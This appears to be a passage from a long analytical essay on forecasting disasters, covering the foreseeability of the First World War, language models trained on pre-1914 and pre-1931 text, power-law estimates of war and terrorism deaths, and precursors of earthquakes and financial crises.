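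Treating the crises as one series is a problem, however, because they did not all involve the same opponents. The two Moroccan crises set Germany against France and Britain, while the Bosnian crisis and the Balkan Wars set Austria-Hungary against Serbia and Russia. Leng studied repeated crises between the same opponents, as did Colaresi and Thompson, so their findings apply to each of these two disputes separately.

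Some of the disputes between the European powers were easing before 1914. Neiberg (2018), in *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War*, says that France and Germany had resumed normal and even productive relations after 1911, and that Germany had largely stopped trying to rival the British navy. In late June 1914, British and German sailors were getting drunk together at Kiel. The Balkan dispute had not improved in the same way, but most Europeans expected any new crisis to come on the Rhine or in the North Sea, where the danger had been falling. A forecaster who concentrated on the Balkans would have been more worried, but would have had only two crises to go on.

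### The case that the war was improbable

Other scholars stress how many things had to coincide for the war to happen. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that Austria-Hungary had to want a war with Serbia, Germany had to be willing to back it, and Russia had to refuse to give way, and that these developments had largely separate causes. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) similarly presents the war as the result of decisions in several capitals, any of which could have gone differently. Holger Afflerbach and David Stevenson titled their 2007 essay collection on the subject *An Improbable War?*

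The murder of the archduke created several of the missing conditions at once. It removed a man who had urged caution towards Serbia and Russia. As Neiberg describes, it also made Austria-Hungary the injured party in a Balkan quarrel for the first time in decades. At the time, Britain was preoccupied with Ireland, and France with the trial of a politician's wife who had shot a newspaper editor. Leaders in Vienna and Berlin thought circumstances were unusually favourable and might never be so again.

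Neiberg also points to the speed of the 1914 crisis. Diplomats had taken months to settle earlier disputes, but on 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum, which left no time for such methods. If the powers had avoided war with each other in earlier crises because they had months to talk, that record was little evidence about how a crisis lasting days would end. But only a small circle could have known to discount it before the ultimatum was delivered, less than two weeks before Britain entered the war.

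Even then, other outcomes were possible. MacMillan thinks peace was still possible until very late in July. Morgan-Owen (2025) notes in *Imagined War* that Germany could accept a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia for much of the crisis, as could the British foreign secretary for a short time in mid-July. If Austria-Hungary had moved faster, the war might have stayed local.

These arguments are strong against the claim that war was inevitable, but much weaker against the claim that it had become more likely. A war with a 30% chance of happening would also need several things to go wrong together, and historians could afterwards list the points at which it might have been avoided. To show that the danger had not been rising, historians would have to show that the same kind of bad luck would have been as likely to cause a general war in 1905.

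A reply to the contingency argument on the blog Chicago Boyz emphasizes the long-held aims of individuals. According to the reply, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the German chief of staff, had repeatedly proposed a preventive war against Russia and civilian politicians had refused every time, but the assassination of Franz Ferdinand gave him his opportunity. This history is evidence of both a standing danger and restraint by the politicians. One reader objected that chance may decide who is in office when an opportunity comes. Another asked whether Moltke would have had to drop the idea within a few years, once Russia had become too strong.

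The second reader's question is close to the central disagreement between Lebow and William Thompson. In *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003), Thompson argues that Europe's rivalries had become so entangled that a clash in one was increasingly likely to pull in the others. No particular trigger was bound to cause a general war, but the system had become ripe for one, and if one trigger failed, another might come along. Lebow thinks the dangerous conditions might soon have passed. If crises had continued at the earlier rate, there would have been one or two more by 1917, when German generals expected to have lost their chance. Whether avoiding war in 1914 would have meant avoiding it altogether depends on how those crises would have gone, which nobody can know. Thompson's account seems the most plausible because it explains why a Balkan murder could start a general war without implying that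 it had to.

### What people predicted

Many people imagined a great war before 1914. Invasion stories were so popular in Britain that the humourist P. G. Wodehouse parodied them in 1909. In his parody, which Morgan-Owen quotes, nine armies invade England at once. Like the hijackings imagined before 2001, these stories show only that people could conceive of the event.

Some predictions of what the war would be like were very good. In 1890 Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who had led Prussia's armies in the wars of German unification, warned the German parliament that the next war would be between whole peoples and might last seven years. The Polish banker Ivan Bloch correctly argued in 1898 that modern weapons would make a large war ruinous. But as *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) explains, he wrongly took this as a reason to think that such wars had no future. Norman Angell's *The Great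 Illusion* (1910) became famous for the related argument that a war between economies as closely linked as Europe's could not be profitable.

Some observers were still optimistic in the last months of peace. In the spring of 1914 the British journalist Henry Noel Brailsford, who had just helped to investigate atrocities in the Balkan Wars, wrote that "there will be no more wars among the six great powers". The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, thought international affairs were calmer than they had been for years. Afflerbach, cited by Morgan-Owen, sees as much evidence that the repeated war scares led people to expect a negotiated escape as that they led people to expect war.

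Statements made after the outbreak are less useful. *Prophetic Times*, a study of wartime prophecy, reports that the Belgian writer Maurice Maeterlinck said in 1916 that reason had more or less foreseen the war but had hardly believed in it. This may accurately describe many people's state of mind, but it is also what hindsight bias would lead someone to say. Memories of complete surprise are also suspect, since Jones and Weinrich, in *The Pre-1914 Period*, trace the familiar picture of a golden pre-war age to the shock of 1914.

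### What investors expected

Bond prices are a better record because investors set them at the time and lost money if they were wrong. When investors fear that a government will go to war, borrow heavily and perhaps default, they sell its bonds. The price falls, and the yield, which is the yearly interest as a percentage of the price, goes up. Ferguson gives the following yields on government bonds for the summer of 1914:

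| Date | Britain | France | Russia | Austria | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33% | 3.59% | 4.13% | 4.71% | 3.90% |
| 10 July | 3.30% | 3.62% | 4.13% | 4.65% | 3.92% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | 3.62% | 4.13% | 4.94% | 3.92% |
| 24 July | 3.33% | 3.69% | 4.13% | 5.00% | 3.95% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | 3.64% | 4.24% | 5.13% | 4.11% |

The crises over Morocco and the Balkans before 1914 caused "scarcely a tremor" in London bond prices. After the archduke died on 28 June 1914, British yields fell slightly for almost three weeks. The earliest mention Ferguson could find in the English-language press that the crisis might cause financial trouble was on page 19 of *The Times* on 22 July. By the end of the month, panic had closed the stock exchanges of continental Europe, London and New York.

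Ferguson concludes that the war was not highly probable beforehand, since more people would otherwise have seen it coming. He therefore considers most traditional explanations of it fatally flawed. People knew that a great war was possible, so he does not call it a black swan. He thinks they had no way to attach a probability to it, as John Maynard Keynes later said of the prospect of another European war.

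The calm prices are good evidence only for the weaker conclusion that investors thought war less likely than not. They don't show whether investors put the chance at 2% or 15%. British bonds had lost about 9% by the end of 1914. If investors had expected a loss of that size, a rise in the probability of war from 5% to 15% would have lowered the price by only 0.9% and raised the yield from 3.33% to 3.36%, a smaller change than in a single ordinary week in June. A 50% chance of war would have pushed the yield to nearly 3.5%. If investors expected much heavier losses, the prices would be more informative, but the yearly estimates of 7% to 15% above would still be hard to rule out.

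Austrian bonds may have given an earlier signal. Their yield rose from 4.65% to 4.94% in the week before 17 July, which means their price fell by about 6%. The bonds eventually lost 23% in 1914, so a 6% fall could reflect a rise of about 25 percentage points in the probability of war. But investors may also have been reacting to the prospect of a war with Serbia alone, and part of the fall may have been ordinary fluctuation, because the yield had already been 4.82% in mid-June.

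Investors' surprise does not prove that the war was unforeseeable, for two further reasons. First, Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events moved the London market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He thinks the growing separation of national bond markets is the best explanation, although it does not fully account for London's calm in 1914. Prices had therefore become a less reliable sign of political danger. Second, investors lacked some of the most important information. Only a few people knew that Germany's war plan sent most of its army against France whatever the dispute was about, or that Germany had promised Austria-Hungary its support.

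The same market did react to danger in the 1930s. German bonds fell in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. In October 1938 *The Economist* wrote that few people in the City of London had failed to see a "strong possibility" of war in the previous weeks, and contrasted this with the surprise of 1914. The bond prices are imperfect evidence, because governments were also defaulting and restricting capital exports during the Depression, but they make it harder to argue that markets never react to an approaching war. Hitler had repeatedly broken treaties, and investors remembered what the last war had cost them, whereas investors in 1914 had seen a series of crises end without much effect on their money.

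### Newspapers

Newspapers also record what people thought before they knew the outcome. *Early warning signals for war in the news* (Chadefaux, 2014) compares a weekly index of tension, built from historical news reports, with more than 200 wars since 1900. Reports about conflict rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, the method could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. The signal appeared more than a year before wars between states and about six months before civil wars.

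This is good evidence that many wars are preceded by warning signs. But most of the wars were much smaller than the First World War, and success across 200 wars doesn't mean the signal worked in 1914. The evidence also doesn't show that newspapers can be used to distinguish a coming war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia from one involving all of Europe.

Neiberg says that in the summer of 1914 the assassination had largely left the front pages within days, even in Vienna. When European papers wrote about an approaching war, they most often meant a civil war in Ireland. Morgan-Owen reports that the Welsh press covered Ireland significantly more than Europe in July. Reports of tension over the Balkans had been much more prominent in 1912 and 1913, when no general war followed. An index based on such reports might therefore have been high for two years and then fallen just before the catastrophe.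 In *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, Chadefaux (2017) asks whether such failures come from poor data and models or from something in conflicts that will always be unpredictable.

### Models trained on old text

A forecaster who did not know about the war would provide a useful test of whether it was foreseeable. Researchers have begun to build something like one with language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict text from a large collection of writing. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* points out that ordinary models, like historians, draw on writing that records how the past turned out. Models trained only on older writing might avoid this.

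*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on about 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, from English texts of 1700 to 1913. The researchers gave it descriptions of historical events, with their dates, and measured its bits per byte, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. TypewriterLM's bits per byte began to rise for events shortly before the 1913 cutoff and stayed higher for later ones. An ordinary modern model showed no such rise.

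This shows that the cutoff mostly worked, but it is weak evidence about whether the war was foreseeable. The model may assign a low probability to a sentence about 1914 because of its unfamiliar names and phrases, even if the event was likely. The researchers mention retrospective forecasting as a future use of such models, but they did not report asking this one for the probability of a European war.

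TypewriterLM would also make a poor stand-in for an informed person of 1913. Its best version gave the right year and correct details for only 6.2% of the earlier events Luo and colleagues tested it on. Nearly 98% of its training text came from books in Harvard's library, and the collection contained only works in English. Some later material also got in because the library had dated some long-running series by their first year, so the model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

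A larger model called talkie, trained on text from before 1931, predicted that a second world war would probably not happen, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. This is a single answer about a different war. Luo and colleagues also note that talkie could name the US president of 1936, a fact from after its training cutoff. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes talkie's developers for making claims about its forecasting ability without publishing the evidence needed to reproduce their experiment.

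A better test would use several models, with training cutoffs after each of the four crises, and ask each model for the probability of a general war within five years. If the probability rose with each later cutoff, that would suggest that the written record contained signs of mounting danger. Researchers would also have to ask about feared wars that never happened, to avoid rewarding a model that always predicts war.

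### Crises in the Cold War

The Cold War is a harder test of the idea that repeated crises lead to war. The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Berlin in 1948–49, Korea from 1950, Berlin again in 1958–61, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973. Their political differences were deeper than those between the alliances of 1914, and both sides planned constantly for war. Ferguson calls the early Cold War a near miss. He says there was ample reason to fear another world war over Korea and, in the view of most historians, over Cuba.

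If the risk of war had started at 5% and doubled with each crisis, the chance of surviving all five would have been only about 8%, compared with 33% on the steady pattern and 40% on the halving one. The five escapes therefore count heavily against doubling. A slower increase remains quite possible, because the chance of surviving all five would have been 73% if the risk had risen from 2% to 10% in steps of two percentage points. The Cold War shows that repeated crises between bitter rivals need not end in war, but it doesn't show that the later crises were safer than the earlier ones. The record may also make such crises look safer than they were, because a nuclear war could have left few people to study it.

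Some of the signs that historians find before 1914 also appeared in the Cold War. After the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its nuclear forces. If a war had followed in 1973, historians would probably cite his remark in every account of its origins, just as they cite Russia's resolve not to repeat its retreat of 1909 when they explain the First World War. No war followed, which suggests that a defeated power's resentment is weaker evidence of a coming war than it seems when historians look only at 1914.

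The United States and the Soviet Union also behaved differently after the Cuban missile crisis than the European powers had after 1913. President Kennedy had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev got something in return for retreating. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. These steps made it easier to slow down another crisis, whereas the Austrian ultimatum had forced everyone to hurry.

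Cold War leaders also had stronger reasons for caution. A commenter on Chicago Boyz points out that they had lived through two catastrophic wars, while the leaders of 1914 had experienced nothing similar. Nuclear weapons made it even more obvious how destructive another war would be. But fear of the consequences was not enough by itself to prevent war, since Mulligan finds that the leaders of 1914 also expected a catastrophe and went ahead. A forecaster comparing two series of crises would learn more from checking whether the losing side had received something it could accept, and whether the governments had given themselves more time for the next dispute, than from counting the crises that had passed peacefully.

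## Estimating large disasters from the record of smaller ones

The crises before 1914 and during the Cold War are too few to show how often general wars happen, but smaller wars are much more common. If the size of wars has a stable relation to their frequency, a forecaster can use the small ones to estimate how often the largest happen. Seismologists, hydrologists and insurers use related methods for natural disasters. The method does not depend on what started any particular event, so a forecaster can use it without deciding whether the archduke's murder was bad luck.

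### Heavy tails and the power law

The method suits events whose sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution. In these distributions, enormous events are rare but far more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. Clauset (2019) illustrates this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* by imagining that Americans' heights kept their current average but followed a power law, a well-known heavy-tailed distribution. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

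Under a power law, the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^−α, where α is called the exponent. The rule usually holds only above some minimum size, m. Among events at least that large:

share of events of size x or more = (x ÷ m)^−(α − 1)

If the exponent is 2.4, events ten times as large are about 25 times as rare, whether the increase is from 10 to 100 deaths or from 100 to 1,000. An analyst can therefore measure how quickly frequency falls with size where there are plenty of cases, and extrapolate to sizes where there are almost none.

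Small errors in the exponent matter more the further the line extends. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. About 8.3% of the attacks, or roughly 1,100, killed ten or more people. For these the exponent was 2.4, give or take 0.1. Putting three exponents in that range into the formula gives the following results, where 2,749 is the number of deaths they used for the attack on New York on 11 September 2001:

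| Exponent | Share killing 100 or more | Share killing 2,749 or more | Chance of at least one attack that large, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,480 | 52% |
| 2.4 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2,600 | 34% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 4,560 | 21% |

The estimated frequencies in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 1.6 for attacks killing at least 100 people and by a factor of three for attacks as large as the one on New York. For attacks killing a million people, they would differ by a factor of ten.

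### The chance of an attack as large as 11 September

Clauset and Woodard allowed for this uncertainty in their own calculation. They removed the New York attack from the data to keep it from influencing the result. Then they drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample, calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as New York's, and averaged the answers. The power law gave 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 41%. When they also estimated the curve's starting point from each sample, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to between 18% and 67%. Two other heavy-tailed curves, which the data could not rule out, gave 19% and 11%.

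"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" concluded that the September 11 attack was not a statistical outlier, even though it killed more than five times as many people as the next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007. Using only attacks up to 1998 gave a similar result, so someone could have roughly estimated the chance of an attack this large three years beforehand, without imagining hijacked airliners.

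The range of 11% to 35% still understates how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. When Clauset and Woodard fitted separate curves for different types of weapon and combined them, they got an estimate of 56%. All these figures are high enough to justify preparing for such an attack, but the highest is about five times the lowest.

### Whether the long peace is a trend

In the 1940s the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He could not distinguish the record from one that Richardson's model would produce, even though the record included nearly 60 years that Richardson never saw. For wars with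 at least 7,061 battle deaths, the power law's exponent was 1.53, which means that wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. On this model, the chance of at least one war per century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million, is 43%.

People often call the decades since 1945 the "long peace", because there have been few large wars and none between the great powers on the scale of the world wars. Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the deadliest quarter of the wars on his list.

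| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset tested whether the last row needs a special explanation by simulating histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones but had sizes drawn at random from the whole record. In 62% of these histories, some period at least as long as 1940–2003 had no more than five large wars. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically significant evidence of a change. Even a complete absence of large wars after 2003 would shorten that wait by only a few decades.

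Clauset says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) that the rules that generate war do not appear to have changed. His papers support the weaker claim that any change cannot have been dramatic. A test that needs another century of peace to detect an improvement would miss a fairly large one today. Clauset told Nautilus in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* that a model with information about where wars happened, who fought them and why might need less time to detect a change.

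The evidence for a decline in large wars also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Assuming that large wars begin at random, having five between 1940 and 2003 is between five and six times as likely if the 1823–1939 rate halved as if it continued. But if the pre-1914 rate is the baseline, five large wars are slightly more likely with no change than with a halving, so the long peace looks impressive mainly because it followed the world wars.

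### Pinker and Braumoeller

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence have declined. *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to Taleb, argues that the long peace is a fact about the past and not a prediction, but that it is unlikely to be luck. He points out that wars between great powers fell practically to zero, conscription and the share of national income spent on armies went down, and developed countries stopped planning for war with each other. He adds that scholars had noticed many of these changes decades earlier, so they were not just explaining a lucky run after the fact. He also listed the near disappearance of territorial conquest, but he was writing before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

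The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no long-term decline in how often states start conflicts or in how deadly wars are. According to passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the typical rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that a century with 50 wars has a 13% chance of including one whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. Clauset's exponent would imply about 23% for 70 million deaths, so the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the one between 13% and 43%.

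Pinker replied in National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike* that Braumoeller's count of conflicts mixes major wars with "trivial shots across the bow". The 1998 US cruise missile strike on Sudan was much less likely to escalate than the invasion of Iraq. This is a good objection to treating every use of force as equally likely to become a catastrophe. It is weaker against Clauset, who counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

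Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Doing so makes wars look less deadly over time because the population has grown. Clauset objects that this implies a war in Yemen should become more violent when Canada's population grows. Deaths per person are the right measure of an individual's risk, but a forecaster estimating whether tens of millions will die should use the total number of deaths.

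More recent statistical work suggests that war has changed in some way. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes Spagat and Pinker's objection that nobody should conclude that war was unchanged without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the distribution of battle deaths in the same 95 wars changed, most probably around 1950, though 1939 and 1965 are also likely dates.

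Pinker's evidence is strongest for wars between rich countries, while Clauset and Braumoeller studied the whole world. Clauset notes that wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia as they became rarer in Europe, so the worldwide record may hide a real improvement in Europe. Pinker accepts that wars may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. If the yearly risk of a war as deadly as the Second World War has halved since 1945, Clauset's estimate of a 43% chance per century would fall to about 25%, which is still high.

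### What the method assumes

The estimates apply to the future only if the process that produces events stays the same. The number of deadly terrorist attacks in the database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, although the share killing ten or more people stayed at about 8%. Clauset and Woodard therefore forecast the chance of another attack as large as the 2001 attack in New York between 2012 and 2021 for three different attack rates. They gave 4% to 12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% if there were 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000. The assumed number of attacks affected the forecasts more than the choice of curve did. No attack that large happened, which was the more likely outcome under the first two forecasts.

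Estimating large events from small ones also requires that the same process produce both. Clauset found that the power law for wars fails below 7,061 deaths. It must also fail for the largest wars, because an exponent below 2 implies an infinite average death toll and the human population is finite. Nuclear weapons could make the largest wars either rarer or much deadlier than the power law implies, and no war in the record involved a nuclear exchange.

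Finally, the record must be complete. If historians have forgotten many small wars but remembered the great ones, the record will overstate the proportion of wars that were large. Clauset's figures also leave out civilian deaths, as well as civil wars, which were about three times as numerous as wars between states. He excluded civil wars because they have different causes, so including them would have made the record longer but less uniform.

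### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette disputes the assumption that small and large events have the same causes. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he calls an event a "dragon king" if it is too large to fit the power law that smaller events follow. He thinks an extra mechanism amplifies these events, often as a system approaches a tipping point, and his examples include earthquakes, epileptic seizures and stock-market losses.

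*Prediction* (2010), which Sornette co-wrote, describes the opposing view that a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop growing. If that is right, nothing distinguishes the great earthquake at the start. But if a separate mechanism builds up before a disaster, people might detect it. In a stock-market bubble, for example, investors copy one another and borrow to buy shares, which drives prices up faster and makes a crash more likely. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says that his group gave successful warnings before the American housing market peaked in 2006 and before major falls in Chinese share prices.

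A list of successes is weak evidence without the number of false alarms. Dragon kings are also hard to identify by size. If attacks follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, the largest will be at least 5.5 times as deadly as the second largest about 9% of the time. The gap in deaths between the New York and Sinjar attacks is therefore unusual, but it can be explained without a special mechanism. Braumoeller similarly thinks that the largest wars are much more ordinary than people believe, and that they result from a series of decisions by leaders who do not want to lose.

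But a good fit to a power law doesn't rule out Sornette's idea, because two different mechanisms can produce sizes that closely follow the same power law. The better test is whether the proposed signals appear before crashes and earthquakes more often than at other times.

### Records kept by survivors

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the Earth's geological record therefore underestimate how often disasters such as huge volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts happen.

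In the main example from Ćirković and colleagues, a planet has a 50% chance of an enormous eruption in some period, and its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, about 500 have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the others. People are therefore alive to examine the rocks on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. As the chance of survival approaches zero, so does the number of eruptions that survivors can find, and they conclude that historical records then deserve no confidence at all.

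*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose that some planets have a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, others have a 9% chance, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet. Over ten periods, people would survive on about 0.25% of the dangerous planets and 43% of the safer ones. Someone alive after ten periods therefore has good reason to think their planet is one of the safer ones.

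Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the known chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular record with k eruptions in n periods, all of which people survived, is:

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last part does not depend on P, so an observer who knows the number of eruptions learns nothing more about P from having survived. The value of P that best fits the record is k ÷ n, as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses. The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same structure.

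A defender of the anthropic shadow can question how people should reason about an event that affects how many observers exist. Thomas thinks people should treat the probability of such an event like that of a coin toss, and acknowledges that this is likely to be controversial. His view seems better, because otherwise every ordinary probability estimate would depend on how the outcome affected population size.

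In his view, humanity's long survival is strong evidence about natural risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is about a million times as likely if the yearly risk of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million as it is if the risk is 7 in 100,000. Their survival is weak evidence about dangers that people have created recently. The peaceful end of five Cold War crises also counts fully as evidence, but five cases is a small sample.

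### A frequency without a date

A 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War is equivalent to about 0.56% a year. In a model with a constant rate, the risk is the same in calm periods as in the week after an ultimatum, so the model cannot predict when the next great war will start or what will trigger it. Clauset and Woodard compare such regularities to birth rates, which are stable across a population even though each conception depends on chance.

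The yearly figure is still useful as a base rate. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 18, like the invented one in the first section, would raise that year's chance of such a war from 0.56% to about 9%. Such a sign would have to come from evidence other than the record of war sizes.

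## Precursors of earthquakes, financial crises and ecological collapse

Forecasters can estimate the yearly probability of a disaster from the record of past ones, but they need a precursor to say that this year is more dangerous than most. Researchers have tested possible precursors most thoroughly in seismology, finance and ecology, where disasters are fairly common and people keep taking measurements between them.

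Researchers use measurements from quiet times to avoid selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases to study because they ended in disaster. Choosing cases that way would be like filling in only the row for catastrophes in the first section's table of 100,000 imaginary years and leaving the row for quiet years blank.

### Foreshocks and the L'Aquila swarm

A foreshock is an earthquake that comes shortly before a larger one in the same area. Foreshocks are real precursors, because earthquakes tend to cluster and a small one makes a larger one nearby more likely. But seismologists can call an earthquake a foreshock only once the larger one has happened. *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023) explains that no known feature distinguishes foreshocks from ordinary small earthquakes.

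In early 2009 a swarm of small earthquakes began near the Italian city of L'Aquila. For most of three months none exceeded magnitude 2.7, but they became more frequent in late March, and a magnitude-4 earthquake struck on 30 March. A committee of experts met the next day and decided that the swarm had not significantly raised the chance of a stronger earthquake in the coming days or weeks, according to Physics World's *How to forecast an earthquake*. Local politicians then told residents there was no cause for alarm. In the early hours of 6 April a magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 308 people. Seven members of the committee were charged with manslaughter and convicted in 2012, but an appeal court cleared six of them two years later.

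The committee was also right that nobody could predict earthquakes in the short term, but that did not mean the danger was unchanged. After the disaster, the Italian government set up the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, distinguishes a prediction, which is a definite statement that an earthquake will or will not happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. The commission found no scientific basis for short-term predictions, including those based on radon gas, which some people claimed had given a warning at L'Aquila. It still wanted officials to keep updating the probability of a damaging earthquake and to share it with the public.

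Suppose a town has a destructive earthquake about once every thousand years, or a 1 in 50,000 chance in an ordinary week. A swarm that made one a hundred times more likely would raise that chance only to 1 in 500. Like the sign in the first section, the swarm would be a strong warning but still usually a false alarm. In 2010, van Stiphout and colleagues studied the L'Aquila swarm and concluded that it had not justified an evacuation. A family told that the risk had gone up could still have chosen to sleep outdoors for a few nights, which is far less disruptive than evacuating.

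The 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan also had foreshocks, including one above magnitude 7 about 51 hours earlier. Owen notes that the size and timing of the main earthquake still came as a surprise.

### The signal two hours before large earthquakes

In laboratory experiments and computer models, a fault starts to slip slowly before it breaks. In *The precursory phase of large earthquakes* (2023), the geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet looked for this slow slip in GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The movement would be too small to see in any one record, so they combined 3,026 of them. For each GPS station, they calculated how the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip where the earthquake later started. They compared the calculated movement with the station's measured movement every five minutes, and gave a positive score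 when the two pointed the same way. They then added up the scores, giving less weight to noisy stations.

The total fluctuated without a pattern for 46 hours and then rose in the last two. Bletery and Nocquet repeated the procedure 100,000 times with records from random periods and found a similar rise in only 0.03% of cases.

Adding up thousands of records removes errors only if the errors are independent. But neighbouring GPS stations share some errors, such as those from slightly wrong satellite orbits or atmospheric conditions. Bradley and Hubbard reported in their newsletter, *Earthquake Insights*, that the signal vanished when they removed the noise that stations had in common. They could also produce a similar signal from the common noise alone. Their reanalysis was not peer reviewed, but Bletery and Nocquet confirmed both results in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase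 of slow slip?* (2024).

Bletery and Nocquet replied that removing common noise may also remove real slip. They tested this by adding artificial slip to real GPS noise from before 31 earthquakes, and the noise filter erased the artificial slip too. This is a weak defence, because the filter usually made the artificial slip easier to see when they used noise from other times.

Their other tests gave mixed results. A signal from a slipping fault should depend on where each station stood, so they randomly swapped the calculated movements among stations that had recorded the same earthquake. A signal at least as strong as the original appeared in 6.5% of these trials, which makes chance a much more plausible explanation than the 0.03% figure does. The signal also weakened greatly when they left out the three most influential earthquakes, which carried about 39% of the total weight. But it was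 strongest when they assumed the true locations of the earthquakes, and their main measure of it rose when they added recent events to bring the total to 109. Evidence from another instrument counts against their finding in at least one case. Hirose, Kato and Kimura (2024), in *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, looked for slow slip in records of ground tilt and found no evidence of it.

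Bletery and Nocquet still consider slow slip a plausible explanation for the signal but say its origin is unresolved. The signal is not yet an established precursor. Even if it is real, they could detect it only by averaging over many earthquakes whose starting points they already knew.

Better instruments might one day detect such a signal on a single fault, but false alarms would remain a problem. A year contains about 4,380 two-hour periods. If the signal appeared by chance in 0.03% of them, it would cause about 1.3 false alarms a year. On a fault with a great earthquake every 200 years, there would be about 260 false alarms for each real warning.

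### Credit booms and financial crises

A country has financial crises much more often than a single fault has great earthquakes. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They counted a crisis when banks failed widely and bank shares fell by more than 30%, or when there was a banking panic. A crisis began in about 4% of country-years (one country in one year).

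They call an economy overheated, or in the "R-zone", when debt and asset prices have both grown quickly over the past three years. Debt growth has to be in the top fifth of all country-years, and price growth in the top third. They measured this separately for businesses and households:

| | Businesses | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in debt over three years | More than 9% of GDP | More than 7.6% of GDP |
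| Rise in prices after inflation | Shares, more than about 30% | Houses, more than about 14% |
| Country-years in the R-zone | About 75 | About 114 |
| Crisis within three years | 34 (45%) | 42 (37%) |
| No crisis within three years | 41 (55%) | 72 (63%) |

When neither debt nor prices had grown quickly, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%, compared with roughly 40% after overheating. Fast growth in business debt without fast growth in share prices was a weaker sign, with a chance of about 19%.

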